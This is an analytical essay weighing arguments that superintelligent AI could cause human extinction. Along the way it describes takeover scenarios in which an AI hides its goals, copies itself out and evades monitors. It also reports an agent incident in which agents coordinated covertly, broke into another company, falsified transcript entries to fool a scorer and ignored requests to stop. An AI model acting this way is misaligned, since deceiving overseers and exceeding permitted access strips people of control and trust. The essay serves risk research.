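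Another reply is that earlier societies could not have described later weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes Admiral William Leahy, who predicted during the Second World War, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was technically competent and had taught physics. But without knowing about nuclear chain reactions, nobody would expect that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Nielsen suspects that many economists find extinction risk unconvincing because they have little feeling for how much hidden potential the physical world has.

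Examples like this come only from dangers that turned out to be real. People in 1900 also couldn't describe physically impossible weapons, but nobody remembers those cases. The history shows that not knowing a mechanism is weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger.

The history of the atomic bomb also supports the critics' demand for a mechanism. As Nielsen acknowledges, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt more than an intuition. They told him which materials would undergo fission, why, and how this would lead to a runaway process and an explosion. They could do this in 1939, six years before the first bomb, because people had to understand the mechanism before they could build the weapon. This order might not hold for a superintelligence, because developers could build it without knowing what it would later invent, and it might work out the mechanism itself.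 The time between a warning and a weapon might then be very short, or there might be no warning.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds a case in which the builders missed something. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would be inert. Yet in 1946 physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air and end almost all life on Earth, and had correctly concluded that it would not. They could calculate this because someone had described a mechanism by which the atmosphere might burn, while the designers of Castle Bravo had no similar warning about the lithium.

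Defenders also argue that many routes to catastrophe may exist, so the total risk could be high even if each route is unlikely. If there are 20 independent routes and each has a 2% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

The arithmetic depends on the routes being independent. If every route requires the machine to go unnoticed for a month, and it has only a 5% chance of that, the total can't exceed 5%, however many routes there are. The 2% chance given to each route also needs justification. If the chance is 0.01% instead, 20 routes add up to only about 0.2%.

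This reply also conflicts with the claim that a real pathway would be hard to find. If people have a 5% chance of discovering any particular route, they will miss a single route 95% of the time. On the earlier figures, they would also find nothing 95% of the time if there were no danger, so finding none would leave the estimate at 10%. With 20 routes, the chance of missing them all is only 36%, so finding none would lower the estimate to about 4%. The failure to describe a route is therefore stronger evidence against the danger when more routes are supposed to exist.

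The reply works better against critics who attack scenarios one at a time. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the objection that an AI apocalypse depends on many contingencies, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". They answer that AI is already harmful and gets more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated, which doesn't address the contingencies. A better answer is that a failure at one point ends only that scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that each successive passage of a detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, is less likely to come true on time and describes a less plausible causal mechanism. He may be right, and any long story has this problem, since ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening. But catastrophe could happen in other ways, so the low probability of one story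 doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

Finally, a detailed route to catastrophe may be unsafe to publish. Nielsen quotes an AI investor's complaint that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad. He understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve", because a convincing recipe for ending the world would help someone end it. He followed his own advice when he published his 2026 talk, cutting a section on particular viruses although everything in it was already public. He remarked that critics can call such a discussion too vague without details and irresponsible with them.

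Secrecy makes sense for anything people could use themselves, such as a method for making a virus more lethal. It matters much less for a route that only a superintelligence could follow, because nobody else could use the description. So a defender can't easily claim that a route is both beyond human ability and too dangerous for humans to read about. Reasons can also be checked while being kept secret. Szilard and Einstein gave theirs to a president without making them public, and researchers could likewise show a route to reviewers with security clearance. If those reviewers said they found it convincing, outsiders would have some evidence without seeing the details.

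### What a useful model would need

Cowen's demand assumes that someone could build a suitable model if they tried. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine what such a model would have to contain. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A school that judges teachers only by exam results, for example, may end up with good results and badly educated pupils. The weak form of what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true.

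They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They agree to settle the question with a model. An accurate model might need differential calculus, which neither understands and perhaps nobody has invented yet. A rougher model could still test Bob's argument, but it must at least include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion, and the time the journey takes. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test his argument. A model that includes all three may still fall short, for instance because it leaves out the Moon's diameter, so the method can rule out bad models but can't guarantee a good one.

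Kovarik and colleagues do the same with a four-step argument for extinction. They identify the reason behind each step and ask what a model must contain to represent that reason.

| Step | Reason | What the model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. People will specify their values imperfectly | Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics | Human concerns that are not basic elements of the model | One where the agent's two actions are labelled "help" and "harm" |
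| A2. A wrongly specified goal gives the agent reasons to disrupt the world | It can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources | An environment where the agent can do this | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue with inert parts |
| A3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone | People depend on their bodies and environment, and the agent may remove them first if they object | An outcome that represents extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game where the worst outcome is a crash |
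| A4. Restrictions will fail against a sufficiently powerful agent | The real world offers many ways round them | At least one of four such ways | An imagined model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |

To illustrate the four ways around a restriction, they imagine a powerful robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act on its behalf, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody foresaw, such as "hacking" the human overseer. To represent these possibilities, a model needs other agents that react flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or features that the agent's designer doesn't know about.

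They add two conditions that don't depend on the argument. The first is that whoever builds or chooses the model must at least have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess are a good model of the game but not of a war between medieval kingdoms. The second is that an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker meet this condition, but the real world doesn't. A model that fails it can't support rigorous proofs, though researchers could still run experiments in it.

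Every feature the argument needs makes a model harder to analyse. The fork with four rooms that illustrated the theorems on power-seeking is easy to solve, but it has no people in it, so it can't show whether disruption would kill them. A perfect simulation of the world would include everything in the table, but no team could solve it. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model with all the necessary features might be too complex for rigorous theory. Experiments are the alternative, but they may require increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it is real. They conclude that human extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

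They show that the features are necessary for testing this argument and argue plausibly that each adds complexity, but they only conjecture that the total would be unmanageable. They also assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may be impossible to build. They acknowledge that researchers might split the question into independent parts and study each with a simpler model.

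If their conjecture is right, nobody would have a rigorous model whether or not the danger is real, so Cowen's point that none exists should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. But without a model, the defenders can't claim that science supports their prediction. The conjecture is also a poor excuse for not describing the steps in order, since that doesn't require a solvable model. Even the chalk circle, a toy example, includes an obstacle and several ways past it.

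### What would count against the argument

The weak law is very hard to falsify, because if a powerful machine pursued a badly chosen goal and everyone survived, a defender could always say that it hadn't pursued the goal to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues intend the law as a cautious claim that even people sceptical of AI risk could accept, since it doesn't predict that anyone will build such a machine. Coxon's warning is much bolder because it concerns systems that companies are trying to build now, and some of the claims behind it can be falsified.

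One claim is that developers won't manage to give a powerful system the goals they intend. This claim would look weaker if systems followed their developers' intentions more closely as they became more capable, including in unfamiliar situations where they had no sign of being tested. Another claim is that restrictions fail against capable agents. The OpenAI agents that escaped their isolation in July 2026 are evidence for this. It would be evidence against it if a series of much more capable agents had the time and incentive to escape but failed.

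Defenders may reply that a clever machine would behave well until it was strong enough to win. That is possible, and it makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But if they count bad behaviour, such as escapes, as evidence of danger, they must count its absence as at least slight evidence against it. Defenders who treat every result as confirmation make the argument unfalsifiable, though more careful ones can avoid this.

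*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers the risk one pathway at a time and devotes a section to making it empirically testable. Examining separate pathways is more promising than testing the whole argument, because the only direct test of the whole is to build a superintelligence and see whether humanity survives.

People could also measure how easy a pathway is to find. A government could pay a team to look for one in secret, and test the team on problems with known answers, such as working out the atomic bomb from the physics of 1938. If the team solved seven in ten of these and still found no convincing route from superintelligence to extinction, the 30% figure would be about right, and an estimate of 10% should fall to 3.4%. But people have already solved all the practice problems, so the team's score would show little about its chance of finding a route that only a superintelligence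 could discover.

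## Proposed routes from superintelligence to catastrophe

Several writers have tried to supply the missing mechanism. Some propose a machine that sets out to defeat humanity, and they have to explain how it could escape, gather strength and kill billions of people who would resist. Others think catastrophe could happen without any attack, but then they need a reason why people would let the damage go on.

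### Sudden takeover

The best-known recent scenario takes up the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A company trains an AI called Sable, which does much of its thinking in a form its developers can't read and develops goals nobody intended. It hides these goals, copies itself onto computers outside the company's control, makes money, and recruits people to work for it. It then starts a pandemic, and the survivors come to depend on AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers. Sable makes itself superintelligent only late in the story. By then it no longer needs people, and everyone dies as it remakes the planet for its own purposes.

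Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story to show what one of many possible contests with a superintelligence might look like, not to forecast what will happen. They claim to know how such a contest would end but not which moves would decide it.

Unlike most public warnings, the story has a motive, a channel and a sequence of steps, so a critic can question each step. Sable has to fool the developers testing it. Rival companies' AIs have to miss what it is doing, or at least fail to raise the alarm in time. The pandemic has to go roughly to plan on the first attempt, although Sable can't rehearse it in the real world.

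If a critic shows that one step in the Sable story would fail, Yudkowsky and Soares can replace it with another. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it means the story can't be their evidence for the ending. Their confidence comes from two claims they argue for elsewhere in the book: that developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend, and that the AI will be far more capable than its opponents. The story gives no reason to accept either claim to someone who doubts it. It does rebut the objection that nobody could write down a coherent route to catastrophe.

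### Takeover by numbers

Bostrom credited a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking, manipulating people, earning vast wealth and inventing weapons. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists them in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. One item is the ability to avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop. A machine with that ability can't fail, so including it assumes part of what the list is supposed to explain.

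Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if each copy were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely, because there could be enough copies. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so after training, developers can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

He takes his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and chooses values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training would take 10^30 calculations, and running one copy would take 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run copies for a total of

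10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion and with the American armed forces, which the copies would outnumber by more than a hundred to one. The copies could then grow to billions by earning money to rent more computers or by finding ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

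The number of copies depends on the ratio between the computing power used to train the system and the computing power needed to run it. If each copy took ten times as much to run, there would be about 30 million of them. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, although he notes that her central assumptions taken together would give a higher total than his. An error of this size would not ruin the argument, because 30 million skilled workers would still be a formidable workforce.

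Karnofsky's argument is weaker in what it assumes about how AI systems would behave. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later posts. He thinks anyone who agrees that the machines would win should already be worried, before considering why they might attack. But most governments have an army that could overthrow them, and they are safe because the soldiers mostly don't want to. Karnofsky can fairly say that nobody knows whether AI systems would be as loyal, but he still has to explain why they would attack before his argument gives a route to catastrophe.

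An appendix describes how the copies might survive an attempt to switch them off. They would behave well at first, while people made more of them and put them to work throughout the economy. They would then need a base, perhaps property rented by human allies or a company's own servers. From there they would build up money, factories and weapons until they could overpower everyone else. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people often start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

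This plan has to stay secret, and more copies make that harder. If each copy had a one in a million chance of revealing the plan to people, a million copies would keep the secret with a probability of about 37%, and 300 million would almost certainly fail. This assumes that the copies decide independently, but copies of one model may well all make the same choice. Copies of different companies' models are less likely to agree. Karnofsky says a balance of power between them won't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and will cooperate against us. But the systems' goals may also differ from each other, and they might want the same resources.

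### Whether a machine could kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it wanted to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation alone did not qualify.

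RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examines nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concludes that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the warheads couldn't irradiate all the usable farmland.

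A pandemic is a more plausible threat. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The survivors would be scattered, though. A city of a million would have about a hundred, who might struggle to find each other or keep anything running. To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive worldwide, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The team nevertheless thought a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way.

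Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and one team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their production without international monitors catching it.

So the hypothesis didn't survive very well. Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible, and says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. His team found that an AI would need four abilities, and would fail without any one of them:

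- It must set itself the objective of causing extinction.
- It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It must persuade people to help it, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It must be able to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

The last of these affects the timing of any takeover. An AI that runs on electricity from power stations with human staff would stop running soon after the staff died, so it would have to keep people alive until it had robots to replace them. Both Sable and Karnofsky's copies keep people alive until then. This delay gives people time to act if they recognise the danger.

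Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND looked at the wrong part of the problem. It argues that once an AI has control, it can kill people with fairly simple technology, as past genocides show, and need not hurry. An isolated community that could survive a pandemic couldn't hold out for centuries against a machine that controlled everything else. This is a good reply about the last survivors, but it leaves the earlier step, how the AI got control, unexplained.

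RAND's study also covers only deliberate methods that people already know about. A superintelligence might find an easier one. It might also kill people as a side effect of what it was building, without having extinction as an objective, as defenders of instrumental convergence fear. Vermeer's statement that his scenarios couldn't happen by accident doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to those scenarios.

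### What the agents did in July 2026

The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face provides the best evidence so far on some of these steps. Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each was supposed to work alone.

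Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the service this way between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of the work. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task so the group could learn something.

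They didn't want to escape or harm anyone. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Most of what they did next was an attempt to fool that scorer. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly an effort to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

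OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver, but it also describes agents that already had the right flag and carried on because of the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint investigation, confirms that learning about the scorer was the most common reason and lists finding solutions among the others. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis. The scorer never made the check that the agents were worried about, so breaking into another company served no purpose.

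The incident provides unexpectedly strong support for Karnofsky's premise about coordination. Agents that nobody had connected found each other, divided up the work and made sacrifices for the group. Some even stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group later. This looks a lot like instrumental convergence in a system whose final goal was only a passing score.

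It says much less about the abilities on RAND's list.

| Ability an AI would need | What the agents showed in July |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Nothing. They wanted to pass a test |
| Control of key physical systems | Nothing. They took over servers and accounts, but no factories or weapons |
| Persuading people to help, and hiding | A little. They tampered with their own records, but mainly to fool the scorer |
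| Carrying on without people | Nothing. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and activity fell after many of their runs ended |

The record-tampering is the hardest to judge. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent seemed to run one command but ran another. The false entries were small tests and easy to notice, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But a technique that deceives a scorer may also deceive a person reading the same transcript, so it could have been useful to an agent with a different motive.

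The agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Some refused to take part on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a second agent told it to. OpenAI had run the agents with fewer safeguards than it gives its public models. It later tested the model with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

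OpenAI also had monitoring that would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face, but wasn't running it on these tests. An internal team had already seen an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI says its own security alert led it to the agents on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face, but in Singal's account Hugging Face contacted OpenAI first. Either way, the agents had been at work for over a week. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". That seems right for the early steps of a takeover, and the company could have prevented this incident with tools it already had.

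For this to lead to catastrophe, agents would need a goal that outlasted the test. They might then set up a hidden base inside the company, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and recruit newer models as the company trained them. People would meanwhile keep supplying computers and handing over work. This is physically possible, but it requires agents to keep the same purpose across many runs and several generations of models, whereas the July agents kept up a shared project for a few days.

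### Gradual loss of influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a catastrophe could happen without machines attacking anyone, because people could lose their influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over their work. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger, also ran the interviews with AI researchers about automating research.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, but also because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads only if people pass it on. A government that treats its citizens very badly loses revenue and risks a revolt or a strike. If AI systems can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, that pressure weakens. A state that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages has to care whether its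 people are healthy and educated, but it would have less reason to if that 80% came from a few AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues add that each of these losses would make the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and governments that no longer need voters' taxes could resist that influence less. AI systems that write most of what people read could make all this look normal. Any company or country that held back would also lose out to its rivals. In the end, people might be unable to get what they need to live, even if no AI ever broke its instructions.

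People can follow every step of this route, so it doesn't depend on P3. It doesn't depend on P1 either, because slow automation would be enough. Researchers can also measure parts of it, such as workers' share of income, so it is easier to test than Sable.

This route assumes that institutions would mostly stop caring for people they didn't need, which isn't obvious. Rich countries look after pensioners well, even though most of them don't work. But pensioners can vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. Nobody has seen what happens to a society in which almost everyone is a dependant. People could keep their influence by owning the machines or taxing them, if they arranged this while they still had bargaining power. The argument is much more convincing about a loss of influence than about death, since machines that produced enormous wealth could feed everyone at little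 cost.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt and overwhelming event, such as a takeover by superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from smaller AI harms that build up and weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. A country might survive manipulation, cyberattacks, lost jobs or declining trust individually, but if it suffered from all of them, it would be less able to cope with a war or a pandemic.

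The outcome depends on how well society recovers between shocks. Suppose each shock costs it 10% of its ability to cope, and it regains half of that loss before the next. Its ability falls to about 60% of the original level after ten shocks and about 21% after thirty. If it regains the whole loss each time, it never gets weaker. Kasirzadeh also has to leave the final shock unspecified, so a small part of her mechanism is missing too. This gap is much more ordinary than the one in the argument from P1 to P4, because shocks have destroyed many weakened states, though none has permanently destroyed a global civilisation.

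Accumulative risk also weakens the Distraction Argument, because it starts with harms that already exist. If lost jobs and disinformation are early steps toward catastrophe, people who work on those harms are also working to prevent catastrophe.

### When the speed itself does the damage

GovAI's paper on automating AI research, by Alan Chan and colleagues, traces the dangers back to the intelligence explosion itself. Its co-authors include two people from companies that are automating this research, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known academics. They say that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands working at the frontier. They expect great benefits in science and industry, but also describe three dangers.

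The most familiar danger is that new threats arrive faster than society can adapt. The paper names pandemics that someone starts with the help of AI, attacks on critical infrastructure, and mass unemployment. Whether faster progress makes this worse depends on how much it also speeds up defences. Suppose a new destructive technology appears every ten years, and a defence against it takes five years to research and two more to manufacture and distribute. The world then lacks a defence against the latest threat for seven years in every ten. If AI makes research ten times faster but factories and governments do not speed up, a new threat appears every year, while each defence takes two and a half years.

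With acceleration, each threat lasts for a much shorter time, but two or three are present at any moment instead of at most one. This helps if the total time people are exposed to each new technology is what matters, but it could be disastrous if governments can manage only one emergency at a time. The danger also grows if AI speeds up attack more than defence, and nobody knows whether it does. GovAI's claim that the developments "could" arrive much faster than society can adapt is about as strong as this evidence allows.

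The second danger GovAI identifies is that people may have little or no oversight of the automated research, so that superintelligent systems might escape control permanently and push humanity aside. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen 2026) illustrates the oversight problem with 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or around 10^12 tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 10^8 words a day, one ten-thousandth as much. If computing power keeps growing as it has, that fraction falls to about one millionth within four years.

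People would therefore need trustworthy AI systems to summarise the work for them. Lermen doubts that researchers would have these in time, because capability research is easier to automate than alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as people intend. Tests give a clear pass or fail for a program, but nobody has a comparable test for honesty. A system may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on its Mythos model, whose internal states showed signs of recognising a test in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

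However, reviewers can sample transcripts instead of reading them all. If 7% of transcripts contain false entries, as in the July incident, a random sample of 30 will include at least one about 89% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the false entry. Sampling also fails when the important event is rare. If one transcript in a million records a serious betrayal, reading 500 gives a one in 2,000 chance of seeing it. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable", which is roughly what Lermen predicts.

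Lost oversight causes harm only if the systems also do something harmful. Lermen's argument relies on alignment failing, and then on a system capable enough to stop people from retraining or replacing it. He explains specifically why nobody would notice, but describes what the system would do next only in fairly general terms. The paper does show why P1 matters more than it seemed to when the question was only whether AI would become superhuman, because people can check a smaller share of the research as it speeds up.

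The third danger GovAI describes is that a small lead could become decisive. If AI software doubles in quality every year, a company three months ahead of its rival has software about 1.2 times as good. If it doubles every month, the same lead means software eight times as good. Even if every AI does what it is told, the leading country or company might then overpower its rivals, or a group inside a government might no longer need to respect the courts or parliament.

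A lead of that kind gives less advantage if the rival can steal or copy the software, or if the leader needs years to turn it into weapons and factories. But GovAI adds that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict. A government that believed, perhaps wrongly, that a rival was weeks from an explosion might attack first. This route could therefore lead to war even with r well below 1, if enough powerful people believed otherwise.

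The recommendations follow from the three dangers. To make automated research visible, GovAI proposes that auditors work inside the leading companies and that the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast the research is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in important decisions. To steer an explosion, governments could set safety requirements and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, monitor the riskiest experiments and be ready to stop them, and require companies to do AI research on isolated networks. The July agents got onto the internet through an internal service that was allowed to download software, so an isolated network would probably have stopped them from reaching Hugging Face, though not from messaging each other.

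GovAI also wants countries to share incident reports, make clear how deterrence would work during an intelligence explosion so that nobody escalates by mistake, and develop ways to verify agreements on pace before they need them. Finally, it proposes that AI should follow the law, that citizens and branches of government should have the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI, and that governments should draw up emergency plans for major attacks, mass unemployment, international instability and a loss of control.

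The paper calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary, and attributes the view that AI could fully automate AI research within a few years to "some experts".

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from a similar acceleration, in which a century of technological progress takes only a few years. They give a longer list of "grand challenges", including takeover by AI, takeover by the people who control it, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, competition for resources in space, and damage to society's ability to work out what is true. They object to the common view that humanity will either fail at alignment and lose control for good or succeed and let AI solve the rest, because some decisions would come too early to leave to a superintelligence and some would be hard to reverse.

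MacAskill and Moorhouse's list also has an entry for unknown unknowns, and their examples of destructive technology include ones that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. Allowing for these seems sensible. Someone listing the dangers of the next hundred years in 1925 might well have included poison gas and aerial bombing, but hardly computer viruses. Unknown unknowns are only one of the ten entries, and the other nine don't depend on them, whereas the argument from P1 to P4 relies almost entirely on unknown dangers. Governments can't do much about dangers they can't identify, but they can get better at making decisions quickly, which MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend alongside work on the challenges that people can already name.

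## Estimating the probability when the route is unknown

The standard definition of risk comes from two American consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, asked what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. To answer, an analyst lists the scenarios and writes each one as a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole list:

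R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They rejected the shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, but few people would consider them the same risk.

Someone who argues from P1 to P4 can specify x, human extinction or something close to it, and may offer a figure for p. But the mechanism gap leaves s blank, so p isn't based on steps that anyone could check.

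Kaplan and Garrick faced a milder version of this problem. Critics of a large study of American reactors objected that any list of accidents is finite, and they worried about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that every alternative to reactors has unlisted dangers too. They also added a last line to the list, called "other", for all remaining scenarios. An analyst can estimate its probability from the fact that no such accident has happened yet. If unforeseen accidents happened on average once per 100 years of reactor operation, the chance of seeing none in 400 years of operation would be only about 2%, so 400 years without one would be good evidence that the true rate is lower.

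The argument from P1 to P4 names no specific route to catastrophe, so all of the probability falls under "other". No superintelligence has ever run, so there is no record of years without catastrophe from which to estimate that probability. Sable, RAND's scenarios and gradual disempowerment add some specific routes, but anyone who expects a superintelligence to find a route of its own still has to put most of the probability under "other".

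Kaplan and Garrick thought people could still estimate probabilities when data were lacking. They used "frequency" for something people can count in repeated trials and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. Your probability for an event is 10% if you are as confident of it as you would be of drawing a number no higher than 100 from a basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. In this sense, it is meaningful to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction. But they also held that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probability, and people who study AI have much of the same information and disagree enormously.

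### Multiplying premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the danger without tracing a pathway. He divided the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplied the probabilities. By an existential catastrophe he meant an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

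| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
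| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A critic can now say which premise she rejects and how much that changes the total, but the mechanism gap remains, mostly in premise 5. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and his 40% covers everything that would have to happen between damage on that scale and the end of human control. With his other values unchanged, putting premise 5 at 5% lowers the total to 0.6%, and putting it at 90% raises it to 12%.

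In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total. Even certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably raised his probability for a later premise as well.

The main objection to this method is what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the more premises an argument has, the lower their estimate for its conclusion. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than about 53% from six premises or 12% from twenty, whatever the evidence. The number of premises is also partly a matter of choice. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, includes a separate condition that some systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are still in training.

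Carlsmith discusses this bias and two other problems. One is that people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when estimating a later one. Someone asked without any context whether AI will permanently disempower humanity might say 20%. But premise 5 concerns a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, and in that world she might say 40%. If she uses her first answer by mistake, she halves the total. The other problem is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, for example if people build such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

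As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, because he was used to thinking about the original six. He also noted that a short argument can mislead in the opposite direction from a long one. "A superintelligence would win" is a single premise, but it may depend on as many conditions as a long list contains.

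When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He added that he mostly discusses the subject with people who are worried about it. Forecasters rarely disclose this much, and these details make his 5% look more like a rough order of magnitude than a measurement.

### Adding up the routes

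In Carlsmith's argument every premise has to be true, whereas only one of several separate routes to catastrophe has to succeed.

A route of five steps, each with a 50% chance, succeeds with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. If there are twenty such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (31/32)^20 ≈ 47%

Now suppose they all begin with the same step, such as hiding the machine's intentions from its developers. If that step fails, every route fails. If it succeeds, each route has four steps left and a 1/16 chance, so the total is

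0.5 × (1 − (15/16)^20) ≈ 36%

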